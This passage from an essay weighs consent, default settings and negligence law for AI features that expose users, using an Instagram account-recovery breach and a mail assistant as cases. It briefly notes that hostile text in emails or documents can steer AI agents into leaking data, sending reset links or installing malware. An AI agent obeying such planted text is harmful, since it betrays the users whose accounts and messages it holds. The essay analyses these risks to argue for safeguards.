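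Unlike the surgeons, who can't ask their patient, the mail company can ask Ana. If it is confident that she would agree, it loses little by asking, and if it isn't, it shouldn't claim her hypothetical agreement. (Whether she agrees by leaving a setting alone is a separate question.) The argument from hypothetical agreement suits her brother's case better, because the company can't reasonably seek permission from everyone who has ever written to one of its users and so has to decide on their behalf. He might have agreed to an assistant that reads his letters to help Ana find an address. It is much harder to imagine him agreeing to one that could forward them to a stranger without asking her, when a simple approval step would have prevented it.

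Whether users would have agreed to a feature depends a good deal on how it is described, and firms naturally describe it at its best when they imagine users' consent. Most Instagram users would probably have agreed to faster account recovery, but presumably none would have agreed to a tool that sent reset links to any address a stranger typed in.

### Paying instead of asking

Nozick sets out three ways a society can treat an act that risks violating someone's rights. It can forbid the act even if no harm follows, permit it if the person who acts compensates whoever is harmed, or permit it if that person compensates everyone exposed to the risk.

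Paying everyone exposed fits best with the idea that exposure is itself a wrong. Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, defend a theory of this general kind, proposed by David McCarthy, under which people are liable for imposing the risk itself. Instagram would have to send about 1.3 cents to each of 3 billion people, and sending each payment would cost many times that. Nozick points out that the recipients could pool their payments to compensate the people actually harmed. The pool would come to about $40 million, or $2,000 for each victim. Paying only the victims would therefore cost the firm the same in compensation and require far less administration.

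Some people who impose risks can't pay for the harm they might cause. Nozick finds this awkward, since forbidding them to act limits their freedom even though they might never hurt anyone, while allowing it leaves others to bear any harm without compensation. Meta can pay, since its profit for the second quarter of 2026 was $15.8 billion, which works out to $40 million in under six hours. A start-up with five employees and access to 100,000 mailboxes may not be able to, so it might owe its users insurance before anything else.

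Nozick thinks a firm could not skip consent and simply pay afterwards. On his account, people may act first and pay later only when getting consent beforehand is impossible or very costly, and even then great savings alone are not enough to justify it. One of his reasons concerns how the gains from a deal are divided. If a firm has to buy permission, the owner can hold out for a share of the profit, but if it only has to cover her loss, it keeps the whole profit and she is at best as well off as before.

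When an attack exposes private information, it may be impossible to compensate people for the loss. A firm can repay stolen money and perhaps the income from a lost account, but no payment will make a stranger forget what he read in a letter about a miscarriage or a debt. A firm also can't pay people it can't identify, such as correspondents whose letters an intruder may have read. Compensation is a reasonable part of what a firm owes for the risk that remains after precautions, but it is a poor excuse for skipping those precautions or not asking for people's consent.

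### Profit, thieves and safekeeping

Users benefit from many of these features, and nearly every theory above gives that some weight. But the benefit has to come from the exposure, so a firm can cite its product's usefulness to defend only the parts of the design that made it useful. Instagram's missing address check brought account owners no benefit.

A firm's profit matters to how fairly the gains and burdens of a risk are shared, though profit alone doesn't make the risk wrong, since bus companies profit too. Keating (2000), in *Distributive and Corrective Justice*, argues that tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, should give more weight to the fair apportionment of the burdens and benefits of risky activities. In *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability*, Keating notes that courts often appeal to fairness when they make businesses pay for accidents, while scholars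 mostly discuss efficiency. If an assistant earns a firm millions and a few thousand people lose their accounts, leaving the losses with them seems unfair even if the firm was careful. Profit also weakens the firm's claim that it and its users are exchanging risks with each other, as drivers do.

In all of these cases, the thief who chose to take the account is more to blame than anyone, but that doesn't excuse the firm. An account-recovery system exists to tell owners from impostors, so the firm can't treat an impostor as a surprise. Similarly, a locksmith who gives a copy of your key to anyone who asks can't treat a theft as a surprise, because locks are meant to prevent theft. We would excuse a shop that sells a kitchen knife to a future burglar, because we don't expect shops to answer for what strangers do with ordinary goods.

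The locksmith comparison works because you had relied on him. A firm that holds people's accounts and messages has also taken on something like safekeeping, whatever the law calls the relationship. A cloakroom attendant owes your coat more care than a passer-by does, because the attendant invited you to hand it over and you can't watch it once you have. This seems to me the best reason to judge an AI feature more strictly than other risks of the same size. A driver who exposes a stranger to a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $2,000 has done nothing unusual, but a cloakroom that adopts a faster way of returning coats, knowing it will give a few of them to thieves, owes an explanation to the people whose coats it already holds.

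Ana's brother sent his letters to Ana, not to her mail company, but the company accepted them, stores them and controls who can reach them. He can't protect them any better than she can. If the duty of safekeeping comes from an agreement, the company owes it only to Ana. But the duty may instead come from having control over something that another person can't protect, which explains the cloakroom case at least as well. The company would then owe it to her brother too.

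## Does leaving a feature switched on count as agreeing to it?

A mail company that switches on an assistant for everyone may claim that Ana has agreed to it, because she could have turned it off and didn't. If she has agreed, it hardly matters whether the company could have justified the risk without her consent.

### What counts as agreement

Consent to a risk is valid only if the person knows roughly what she is agreeing to, has a real alternative, and does something to show she agrees. A patient has not consented to surgery if she signs a form in a language she can't read, or if she signs because the hospital will otherwise put her out on the street.

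Doing nothing can count as agreement. In "Tacit Consent and Political Obligation" (1976), the philosopher A. John Simmons imagines a chairman who tells his board that the next meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, and asks if anyone objects. Nobody speaks, and they all seem to have agreed. But Simmons argues that their silence counts as agreement only because they know the chairman is asking them, have a definite period in which to object, and can object easily and without suffering much for it.

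If the mail company switches on the assistant without telling Ana, her silence doesn't count as agreement, because she doesn't know there is anything to object to. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media posts about harms from AI, quotes a user who found that a firm had enabled a setting without telling them and called it "a massive invasion of my privacy".

A notice with an off switch is better. Suppose the company emails Ana a month before the launch, explains what the assistant can do, and includes a link that turns it off. If she reads the email, understands it and decides to leave the assistant on, she is in much the same position as a silent board member. But the company can't tell her apart from a user who never opened the email. If a third of its users read the notice and nobody turns the assistant off, the company has agreement from at most a third of them and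 doesn't know which third. The notice also has to mention the risk. If it announces only a "smarter inbox", Ana won't learn that a stranger's email might be able to steer the assistant.

Many firms also treat continued use of a service as acceptance of new terms. David Hume mocked a similar argument about government in his essay "Of the Original Contract" (1748). He compared it to claiming that a man carried onto a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's authority by staying aboard, when he could leave only by jumping into the sea. Ana's position is less desperate, but her bank, landlord and doctor all use her address, and she chose the service ten years before it had an assistant. If she can't turn the assistant off, her staying shows only that she would rather have her mail with it than lose her mail. (A lawsuit over Gmail concerns a change of this general kind.)

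### How much defaults decide

Inaction would be better evidence of agreement if people usually changed the settings they disliked. Research on defaults suggests that many don't.

In the best-known study, *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Johnson and Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine moving to a new state and deciding whether to be an organ donor. When the default was not to donate, 42% ended up as donors, compared with 82% when the default was to donate and 79% when there was no default and people had to choose. Changing the answer took one click, so effort explains little of the gap between the two defaults.

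Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries. Where people had to register to become donors, between 4% and 28% had done so. Where the law presumed consent, between 86% and more than 99.9% counted as donors because they hadn't registered an objection. Collins, in *Does presuming you can take a person’s organs save lives?*, criticises well-known writers for describing these figures as the share of people willing to donate. The figure was 99.98% in Austria and 12% in Germany, and it is hard to believe that Austrians were eight times as willing as their neighbours. The default mostly determined whom the state counted as agreeing, and actual donations differed much less. Johnson and Goldstein estimated that presumed consent raised them from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people, and a later review, *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), treats presumed consent as one factor among many.

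Defaults also affect choices other than organ donation, which could be a special case because people dislike thinking about death. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets, covering 73,675 observations, on choices ranging from insurance to green electricity. On average, making an option the default increased its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), or about 27 percentage points for yes-or-no choices. The results varied widely. The default had a clear positive effect in 46 datasets, no clear effect in ten, and the opposite effect in two.

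Defaults influenced people more in consumer decisions, and when people took the default as a recommendation or as the existing state of affairs. An assistant that is already switched on in a familiar mailbox fits all three conditions. Ana may leave it on because she assumes her mail company wouldn't switch on anything dangerous. She would then be relying on the company's judgement about the risk rather than accepting the risk herself.

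Critics suspect that these averages are too high, because journals prefer to publish studies that find an effect. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) re-analysed a large collection of studies of nudges, which change how a choice is presented but leave every option open. Correcting for this bias reduced the average effect for the group that includes defaults from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43. They regard the evidence for that group as inconclusive. Goldstein himself co-wrote *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022).

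According to *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, DellaVigna and Linos found that nudges raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in academic journals but by only 1.4 points in trials that two nudge units ran on 23 million people. These figures cover all kinds of nudges, so they may understate the effect of defaults. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked their own set of studies for publication bias and concluded that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing, though they warned that one of their tests is unreliable when results vary this much.

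Uncertainty about how much defaults affect people's choices doesn't help the mail company's case for having the assistant on by default. If the effect is large, the company can't treat inaction as agreement. If it is small, most people who want the assistant will turn it on themselves, so the company loses little by leaving it off.

More direct evidence on software settings comes from Lawenda (2026), *Who sets the consent signal?*, which examined 3.4 million websites in five countries to see which told AI companies not to train on their content. On website platforms that set this refusal by default, 60% to 95% of sites had it, compared with at most 2.1% on platforms where owners had to switch it on. This wasn't an experiment, so owners who chose different platforms may have differed in other ways. But publication bias can't explain the gap, because Lawenda counted every reachable site on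 his lists.

Lawenda uses the term "delegated consent" for a signal that a platform sets on the owner's behalf. On the Czech list, platform and hosting defaults account for 78% of the refusals. An AI company could reasonably object that most of these owners never decided anything. By the same reasoning, a mail company can't say that users chose an assistant because they left it on.

The evidence on AI features is thinner. In *Imposing AI*, Beignon, Thibault and Maudet (2025) collected 90 examples of AI features from 53 programs and apps that had previously worked without generative AI. Some features were on by default, and some had no off switch. Snapchat's assistant stayed at the top of the conversation list, and users couldn't remove it. The researchers gathered examples from their own use, people they knew and social media, and warn that the collection isn't representative. It shows how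 firms impose AI features, but not how often they do so or how many users would have turned the features on.

### What users say they want

Surveys suggest that many people want control over AI features, though few ask directly about defaults. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February (*American Trends Panel Wave 187*, 2026) and reported in June that majorities thought AI was advancing too quickly and would put their personal information at risk (Pew Research Center, 2026). Over a third of US adult consumers have no interest in AI on their devices, according to a Circana report cited in BGR's *Many Users Don't Want AI On Their Devices For One Simple Reason*.

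EMARKETER's *AI assistants face consumer skepticism, value concerns* describes a more relevant YouGov survey, in which 31% of US adults said they would drop a product if they couldn't turn off its AI assistant features. The share who would leave is probably much lower, because people often threaten to leave services and then stay. But if they stay because leaving is too much trouble, that supports Hume's point.

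Weekly Voice's *New Shift AI Consumer Survey Finds AI Adoption Is Surging* (2026) reports a survey of over 1,400 people by Shift, a browser company with a commercial interest in the answers. Of those surveyed, 53% said AI improved their time online, 51% said customisable AI was important, and 44% worried about AI taking unauthorised actions. Agile Brand Guide's *The Intentional AI Imperative*, which appears to draw on the same survey, adds that 26% had found it difficult to disable AI features they didn't want.

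These answers are good evidence that people want an off switch, but weaker evidence that they want features to be opt-in, because someone can want to be able to turn a feature off and still be happy to find it on.

### The case for switching features on

People who would benefit from a feature often never find the setting. Johnson and Goldstein cite a poll in which 85% of Americans approved of organ donation, but only 28% had signed a donor card. If Ana has a partially sighted neighbour, an assistant that reads out a short summary of each morning's mail might help him more than anything else on his computer, but he may never hear of it if he has to switch it on himself.

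Asking everybody also has a drawback. If a phone, a mail service and an office program each ask about ten new features a year, a user gets thirty questions a year, most of them about trivial things. She will learn to dismiss them, including the one about her bank statements.

Security features are the best argument for switching features on by default, because the people who need them most may be the least likely to look for them. Google had encouraged users to adopt two-step verification, its name for two-factor authentication, for years before it started enrolling them automatically in 2021 (Fortune, 2021). Google announced in *Making you safer with 2SV* (Kim, 2022) that it had enrolled more than 150 million people this way and had seen 50% fewer compromised accounts among them. According to 9to5Google, the comparison was with people who weren't enrolled. They may have differed in other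 ways, so the true effect could be smaller, but even a 25% reduction would be a lot of accounts.

Meta, by contrast, had left two-factor authentication optional on Instagram. If its description of the breach is correct, enrolling users automatically could have saved most of the victims' accounts.

Criminals had long used macros, small programs inside Office documents, to install malicious software. Users could run a macro by clicking a button in a warning bar, and criminals wrote documents that persuaded them to click it. In 2022 Microsoft began to block macros in files from the internet by default and removed the button from the warning bar. It paused the change for a few weeks that July after customers complained, some of whom depended on macros for ordinary work. The security firm Proofpoint reported that attackers' use of attachments with macros fell by about 66% between October 2021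 and June 2022. Much of that fall came before the block reached most users, so attackers seem to have stopped using macros early. They switched to other kinds of file, so total attacks fell by less than 66%, if they fell at all.

Google and Microsoft each changed users' settings without valid consent from all of them. Both still seem to have acted well, so a firm doesn't always need consent to change a default.

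### May a default reduce risk but not add to it?

One proposal is that a firm may change a default without asking users if the change reduces their exposure to attack, but must ask if the change increases it. Someone who accepts this rule can approve of Google's decision and still object to Ana's assistant.

There are two good reasons for this asymmetry. A firm that holds people's accounts already owes them protection, so it needs no new permission to protect them better, just as a bank can improve its vault without asking every customer. An unwanted protection is also easier to undo than a leak. A user who dislikes two-step verification loses a few seconds at each login until she turns it off, whereas a user whose letters have leaked can't make them private again.

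The rule puts security ahead of every other benefit, because it lets the firm switch on a safer login without asking but not an assistant. This seems arbitrary when someone like Ana's neighbour might gain far more from the assistant. But the firm can still offer it to him by asking him directly, rather than hiding a switch in a menu. In Johnson and Goldstein's experiment on organ donation, 79% of people chose to be donors when asked with no default, against 82% when being a donor was the default. A firm whose users want its assistant should therefore get most of them by asking. When Virginia required people to state a choice about organ donation, about 24% of the first million said they were undecided. If users are undecided about the assistant, it should stay off until they decide.

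The rule is harder to apply when a feature both reduces and increases exposure. Two-step verification is a mild example, since it keeps thieves out but can also lock out an owner who loses her phone. A harder case is an AI scam filter that reads all of Ana's mail, warns her about suspicious messages and replies to senders it doubts to check who they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the filter prevents 50 thefts a year per million users, but attackers manipulate it to commit 5 new ones.

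A rule against any new route of attack is too strict, because it would forbid this filter even though the filter prevents ten thefts for each one it causes. A rule that considers only total harm would easily allow the filter, but it might also allow nearly anything else. Meta could have defended its recovery tool under such a rule, because returning stolen accounts to their owners also reduces harm.

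It is better to separate the feature's parts, because the warnings probably prevent most of the 50 thefts and the power to send replies probably causes most of the 5. The mail company can switch on the warnings for everyone and leave the replies off until Ana asks for them. If it can't separate the protection from the risk, it should have evidence that the feature makes even the most exposed users safer, since average safety can improve while a group that attackers target becomes less safe. It can collect that evidence from volunteers before changing anyone else's settings.

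### What Microsoft and Meta chose

Microsoft's Recall, announced in 2024, regularly saves pictures of what is on a Windows user's screen so that she can search them later. This record would be valuable to an intruder, even though Recall isn't an agentic feature, since it takes no actions for her. Microsoft first planned to have Recall on unless users opted out. After an expert called it a "security disaster", the company made it opt-in and then postponed the launch, as 9to5Mac (2024) reported. Microsoft promised in *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* that Recall would stay off unless the user actively chose it. Users still had to opt in when the general rollout began a year later, according to ITPro's *Third time lucky?*.

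Making Recall opt-in did not settle whether it was safe. The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster* reported in September 2026 that a researcher who had broken the original version had also got into the rebuilt one, and that Microsoft considered the feature to be working as designed. If the researcher is right, opt-in limits the danger mainly to people who chose Recall and anyone whose messages appear on their screens. Windows Central's *You won* reports that Microsoft has been reconsidering the feature. TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall* describes an alternative Microsoft was testing in October, Context Vault, which users have to install themselves and fill by hand.

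Microsoft was more careful from the start with AI agents in Windows. Its *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) explains that the setting which gives agents their own workspace is off by default, and warns that malicious text in a document could lead an agent to leak data or install malware. Windows Central's *Microsoft has issued an urgent warning to Windows 11 users* quotes the original warning, which told users to enable the setting only "if you understand the security implications". At first, turning on this one setting also gave agents access to six personal folders, including Documents and Pictures. By December 2025, test versions of Windows asked for permission separately for each agent. This is much closer to valid consent, because the user learns about the danger and has to act before it affects her.

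Microsoft hasn't applied the same policy to every feature. Miranda (2026), in *Microsoft prometió un Windows 11 con menos IA*, reports that the Windows 11 26H2 update includes an AI agent in the Settings app that users can't turn off. An agent that only helps people find settings may add very little exposure, particularly if it never reads text from strangers, but users who don't want it still have no way to refuse it.

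Meta AI is the assistant in Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In some countries, Meta adds it automatically to search, messaging and feeds, according to a guide by Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. The guide, *Meta AI*, says users can mute the assistant's chats but cannot turn it off in Meta's apps. The guide is undated and still describes the assistant as running on Llama 3, a model from 2024, so Meta may have changed this since.

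A missing off switch is not always a security problem. If Meta AI does nothing until a user types a question, an unwanted icon is annoying but exposes her to little. The problem is much more serious if the assistant can read messages or change accounts without her asking, and muting its chats wouldn't help.

### Where opt-in fails

Opt-in protects people only if they think before agreeing, and they often don't. The developers in Anthropic's test approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with software practitioners and a survey, found that how closely practitioners monitored an agent depended not only on the risk but also on how much they trusted the agent, how much time they had and how tired they were. Ordinary users probably know less about the risk and have no more time.

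A firm can also design the question to get the answer it wants. Lawenda cites field studies in which preselected options and the position of a privacy notice changed people's responses. He also cites a study in which some notices recorded consent before the user had chosen. Beignon and colleagues describe how Adobe Photoshop greeted users with a pop-up about generative AI and suggested the same feature again after they closed it. A user who gives in after repeated requests has opted in, but her agreement means less than if she could have refused permanently.

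Even thoughtful agreement can go out of date. Suppose Ana agrees in March to an assistant that summarises her mail, and in June the company lets it send replies. Her answer in March didn't cover that, so the company should ask again. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that consent to agents can't be static, because one request may set off many smaller actions across several services. If Ana withdraws her consent partway through a task, the withdrawal may not reach every agent already working on it.

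On shared computers and at work, the person who opts in may not be the person exposed. Only an administrator can turn on the experimental agent setting in Windows, but it then applies to everyone who uses the device. One parent could therefore make the choice for a whole household, though the newer permission requests give each person some protection. An employee who could avoid her company's assistant only by finding another job has no real alternative, even if she signed a policy that mentions it.

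No one asks people outside the service for their consent. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* asks whose consent should govern an agent's effects on bystanders who have never interacted with it. Ana can't consent for her brother, any more than she could agree to surgery for him. She could tell him that she uses an assistant and let him decide what to write from now on, but ten years of his letters are already in her mailbox.

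## When is adding such a feature negligent?

A person harmed by an AI feature can sue for negligence whether or not she agreed to the feature. She must prove that the firm owed her a duty of care, which is an obligation to take reasonable care not to cause foreseeable harm to people in her position. She must also prove that the firm breached this duty by taking less care than a reasonable firm would have, that the breach caused her harm, and that the harm is of a kind courts compensate. Neither carelessness nor harm is therefore enough on its own to make a firm liable for negligence.

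For most victims of the Instagram breach, causation looks simple. By Meta's account, the system sent the thief a link when it should have rejected his request. Damage is harder to prove, because courts restrict claims for purely financial loss and federal courts require a concrete injury. No court had ruled on the Instagram case by early December 2026, so the best guide to the remaining elements, duty and breach, is how judges have treated older kinds of carelessness.

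### Answering for a stranger's crime

Two rules conflict when a thief uses an opening that somebody else left. People must take reasonable care not to expose others to unreasonable risk, but they have no general duty to protect others from criminals. An opinion reprinted in CALI's *Duty As a Function of Foreseeability (Socratic Script)*, a text for law students, calls these "two seemingly contradictory principles of law".

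Courts hesitate to blame anyone but the criminal, partly because he chose freely and partly because it is hard to see where the blame would stop. *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2009) lists some people who could be liable if carelessly raising the risk of somebody else's wrong were always enough. A woman meets a date at a bar where her violent ex-boyfriend sometimes drinks, and the ex-boyfriend beats up the date. A man co-signs a car loan for a friend who is prone to road rage. A company makes fertiliser that terrorists turn into a bomb. American courts have rejected claims much like all three.

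The case against liability is clearest when someone did nothing. If you watch a stranger steal a bicycle and don't call out, you owe its owner nothing in law. A firm that launches an AI feature has acted, and judges treat that differently from doing nothing.

Courts often turn for guidance to the Restatements of Torts, in which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises the case law. Under section 302B of the second Restatement (1965), an act can be negligent because it creates an unreasonable risk that somebody else will commit a crime. The commentary describes two general situations, one where the defendant has a special responsibility for the victim and one where his own act exposed her to a high risk of crime that a reasonable person would have considered. One of its examples is property that offers thieves "a peculiar temptation", a description that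 fairly fits a short Instagram username.

The third Restatement is broader. Under section 7, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has a duty of care, while under section 37 someone who created no risk usually has none. Under section 19, conduct can be careless because it "foreseeably combines with or permits" misconduct by a third party or by the victim. (These sections concern physical harm, so they apply to a stolen account only by analogy.)

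Goldberg and Zipursky think the third Restatement goes well beyond what courts do. Their evidence includes cases in which a driver leaves the keys in the car and a thief takes it and runs somebody over. States that reject the injured person's claim against the driver outright outnumber those that allow it in the typical case by about two to one. In their view, someone who opened the way for a wrongdoer is liable only if both were careless, as in a three-car collision, if the two acted together, or if the defendant had a positive duty to protect the victim or control the wrongdoer.

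Even on this narrower view, Meta would find it hard to deny a duty. Goldberg and Zipursky explain that courts hold people responsible for lending a car or gun to someone unfit to use it, because the lender still controls it. Someone who sells the car outright usually isn't liable. Meta kept control of Instagram. It decides who gets into each account, and it disabled the recovery tool within a day.

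The car cases also suggest that some victims have stronger claims than others. An Instagram user is more like a customer whose garage left her car keys on the pavement than like the pedestrian whom the car thief hits, and courts have long made garages pay when their carelessness lets a thief take a customer's car. Ana's brother could be in either position. If an attacker steals his letters from Ana's mailbox, he is like the garage's customer, because the mail company had custody of the letters. If the attacker writes from Ana's address and tricks him into sending money, he is closer to the pedestrian, and his claim is weaker.

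### The theft of a hospital's staff records

The most useful precedent is the Pennsylvania Supreme Court's 2018 decision in *Dittman v. UPMC*. According to the complaint, thieves broke into the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center's computers, took the social security numbers, tax forms and bank details of all 62,000 current and former employees, and used them to file false tax returns. The employees said the centre had required them to provide the information and then stored it without proper encryption, firewalls or login checks.

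Two lower courts ruled for the medical centre. The trial judge feared hundreds of thousands of lawsuits, saw no accepted standard of care for protecting data, and noted that a hacked company is a victim too. The first appeal court added that no amount of spending could prevent every breach. One of its judges dissented, pointing out that a duty doesn't have to prevent all harm to be worth imposing. The centre itself argued that it had merely possessed the data, and that the criminals had created the risk.

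The Pennsylvania Supreme Court sided with the employees. It reasoned that collecting their data and storing it on an internet-connected computer was affirmative conduct, so the ordinary duty of anyone whose act creates a risk applied, and no new duty was needed. The theft did not remove that duty, because the employees had alleged weaknesses that a criminal might well exploit.

An AI feature fits this reasoning better than the medical centre's computers did. The centre could say that it was only keeping records, as every employer does. Meta changed a working recovery system and gave strangers a new route into accounts, which is hard to describe as a failure to rescue. The Instagram case is weaker in other ways. Employers already owe their staff various duties, and the medical centre's employees had lost money. A court might be less willing to protect holiday photographs on a free account.

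*Dittman* also has limits as a precedent. The judges had to assume that the employees' allegations were true, so they did not decide whether the centre had been careless. Ropes & Gray (2019), a law firm, called it the first decision in which a state supreme court formally recognised such a duty, and courts in other states are free to disagree. In *Cooney v. Chicago Public Schools* (2010), an Illinois appeal court refused to recognise a duty to safeguard personal information after a mailing disclosed details of more than 1,700 former school employees. It reasoned that the legislature had already addressed the problem by requiring notice to the people affected. Pennsylvania also had a notice law, but its supreme court thought this had no bearing on whether a firm must try to prevent a breach. That seems right, because a duty to report harm does not remove the need to take care to prevent it.

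Steenson (2023) reports that courts in some states consider foreseeability when they decide whether a duty exists, while courts in other states have removed it from that decision. The difference matters because judges decide whether there is a duty, and juries usually decide whether the defendant was careless. A judge who finds no duty can end the case before the claimant has seen any of the firm's test records.

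English courts are also reluctant to hold one party liable for harm that another deliberately causes. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), a Scottish appeal that English courts follow, vandals set fire to an empty cinema and the fire spread to nearby buildings. The House of Lords held that the cinema's owners weren't liable because they had no reason to expect a fire. But in *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator who left a customer's front door unlocked while he went to buy wallpaper had to pay for what a thief took. Meta's position looks more like the decorator's. Even so, a hacking victim's negligence claim may fail in England. In *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021), the High Court struck out a customer's negligence claim against a hacked retailer because data protection law already covered the retailer's duties.

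### Does it matter that users had no choice?

On the usual American approach, the fact that users couldn't refuse Meta's tool doesn't in itself mean that Meta owed them more care. In *Dittman*, the employer owed a duty because it had created a risk. The court mentioned that the employer had required employees to hand over their data, but its reasoning would also have covered employees who volunteered it. Similarly, a driver owes the same duty to a pedestrian who has to cross the road as to one who is out for a stroll.

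When users have no choice about a feature, the firm clearly loses a defence. Someone who knowingly and voluntarily accepts a risk may lose her claim or recover less, as a skydiver might after an ordinary bad landing. A firm can't use this defence against people who never knew of the feature or couldn't turn it off. The defence may also fail against many who opted in. Yao (2026) proposes in *Acting with AI* that courts dealing with harm by AI agents give weight to a user's waiver only if it was informed, specific and in proportion to the risk.

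The user's lack of choice could matter more to a judge who follows Goldberg and Zipursky in looking for a special relationship. Courts impose positive duties on prisons and hospitals partly because the people in their care can't protect themselves. An Instagram user is less dependent than a prisoner or a patient, but she can't secure the company's side of the account recovery process herself.

### What a reasonable precaution costs

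The best-known test for breach comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. In January 1944, workers from a tug in New York Harbor readjusted the ropes holding a row of barges. The row broke loose, and one barge, the *Anna C*, hit a tanker whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. Nobody was on board to notice the leak because the man in charge had left 21 hours earlier, and the barge sank with its cargo of flour.

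Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether her owner should have kept someone aboard. He said that this depended on the probability that the barge would break loose, *P*, the size of the resulting loss, *L*, and the burden of adequate precautions, *B*. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a firm is about to launch an AI support assistant that can reset passwords. There is a 5% chance that it has a serious flaw which thieves will use to take 20,000 accounts, and each theft costs the owner $200. A check that would reliably prevent the thefts costs $50,000. The thefts would cost owners 20,000 × $200 = $4 million, so the expected loss is 0.05 × $4 million = $200,000. That is four times the cost of the check, so the firm would be negligent to launch without it. The check is worth its price whenever the chance of the flaw is above $50,000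 ÷ $4 million, or 1.25%.

The result is sensitive to how much an account is worth, which is exactly what the two sides would argue about.

| Loss per account | Total loss if the flaw exists | Expected loss at 5% | Was the $50,000 check required? | Break-even chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $400,000 | $20,000 | No | 12.5% |
| $50 | $1 million | $50,000 | Exactly on the line | 5% |
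| $200 | $4 million | $200,000 | Yes | 1.25% |
| $2,000 | $40 million | $2 million | Yes | 0.125% |

A firm could be right that a dormant account with six followers is worth nothing, but ten years of private messages are worth a good deal to most people, even though they have no market price. If a court counts only money when it applies the formula, it will excuse firms for omitting precautions that users would gladly have paid for.

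Users' lack of choice also matters because the formula depends on how many people the feature exposes. Suppose the firm had made the same feature opt-in and only 5% of those people had turned it on. Thieves could then have taken 1,000 accounts instead of 20,000. The expected loss would be $10,000, and the formula would no longer require the $50,000 check. So a firm that exposes everyone without asking may have to take precautions that it could reasonably skip if the feature were opt-in.

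If the check leaves the feature working as before, the feature's benefits have no bearing on whether omitting the check was negligent. Suppose the assistant saves locked-out owners $3 million worth of trouble. The firm then has good reason to launch it rather than give up that $3 million to avoid an expected loss of $200,000. But the benefits don't justify launching without the check, because the firm could have added it and kept them.

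The benefits do matter when a precaution reduces them. If a strict match to the email address on file turns away 10,000 locked-out owners, at a cost of $20 each, the burden of the check rises from $50,000 to $250,000. That is more than the expected loss, so on these numbers the firm could leave the check out. But it would have to consider other kinds of proof. If a selfie video cost the same $50,000, worked as well and turned away only 2,000 owners, its burden would be $90,000, and the firm would have to use the video instead.

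A jury is unlikely to work through this table. Judges usually tell jurors to ask what a reasonable person would have done, and no one can really say whether the chance of a flaw was 5% or 2%. The formula also treats a dollar the firm saves as equal to a dollar a user loses, so it has the main problem that comes with adding up gains and losses. Still, it helps answer the Pennsylvania trial judge's complaint that there is no accepted standard for data security, because a claimant doesn't need a complete standard. She can name one precaution the firm left out and show that it would have cost little compared with the harm it would have prevented.

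In the Instagram case, the obvious precaution is a test in which someone requests a reset using an address that doesn't belong to the account. This probably costs far less than $50,000. The potential loss was also larger than the final count of 20,225 people suggests, because a reasonable firm estimates the loss before launch, when Meta couldn't have known that it would disable the tool on the same day the method became public.

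### Why doing what everyone else does is not enough

Firms accused of carelessness often reply that their competitors do the same. The Second Circuit rejected that defense in *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), another of Hand's shipping cases. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The tugs' owner had not supplied them with working radio receivers. With radios, the crews would have heard a forecast of worsening winds in time to shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater, as several other tows had done. Only one shipping line equipped its tugs with radios, so the owner had broken no custom of the trade.

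The tugs' owner lost anyway. Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper*, a set of extracts for an economics course, reproduces Hand's reasoning. Hand accepted that reasonable care is usually the same as common care, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must decide what care requires. A good receiver was cheap and fairly reliable, and where some owners had thought one necessary, Hand wrote, "at least we may say that they were right".

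Custom is still good evidence of reasonable care, since firms that run a kind of system every day usually know what it needs. In *Carroll Towing*, the Second Circuit left open whether a barge needed someone aboard at night and suggested that custom should perhaps settle it. There wasn't much of a custom in *The T. J. Hooper*, because some tugs had radios and some didn't.

That last point makes the case a close match for AI features, which are too new to have settled customs. Yao notes that two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, can require approval before risky operations. A claimant could argue that these firms were right and that a mail company is too lax if its assistant sends messages without approval. The mail company could fairly answer that approving a command on a developer's computer is different from approving every reply to a dentist. But it would have to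 explain why approval isn't worthwhile for its own product, and it couldn't truthfully say that no other firm uses it.

Industry custom in account recovery supports the victims' case, because websites have for decades sent password resets only to a known address. Meta's tool did less than an ordinary web form should, so Meta would be defending its own departure from industry practice rather than an industry that lagged behind.

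### Did Meta break its own rule?

Meta published its Agents Rule of Two less than six months before the Instagram breach began, and the recovery tool seems to have had all three properties that an unsupervised agent shouldn't combine under the rule. Anyone could send it a request, even without logging in; it was connected to the system that controls account access; and it could have a reset link sent to an outside address. Meta's own rule therefore required a person's approval or another reliable check. A claimant's lawyer would show the jury this document early, because it makes it difficult for Meta to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the danger of giving an agent these powers.

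The document would show what Meta knew, but wouldn't settle what it had to do. American courts commonly admit a company's internal rules as evidence of reasonable care without treating a broken rule as negligence in itself. Otherwise firms would be safest writing no rules, or very lax ones.

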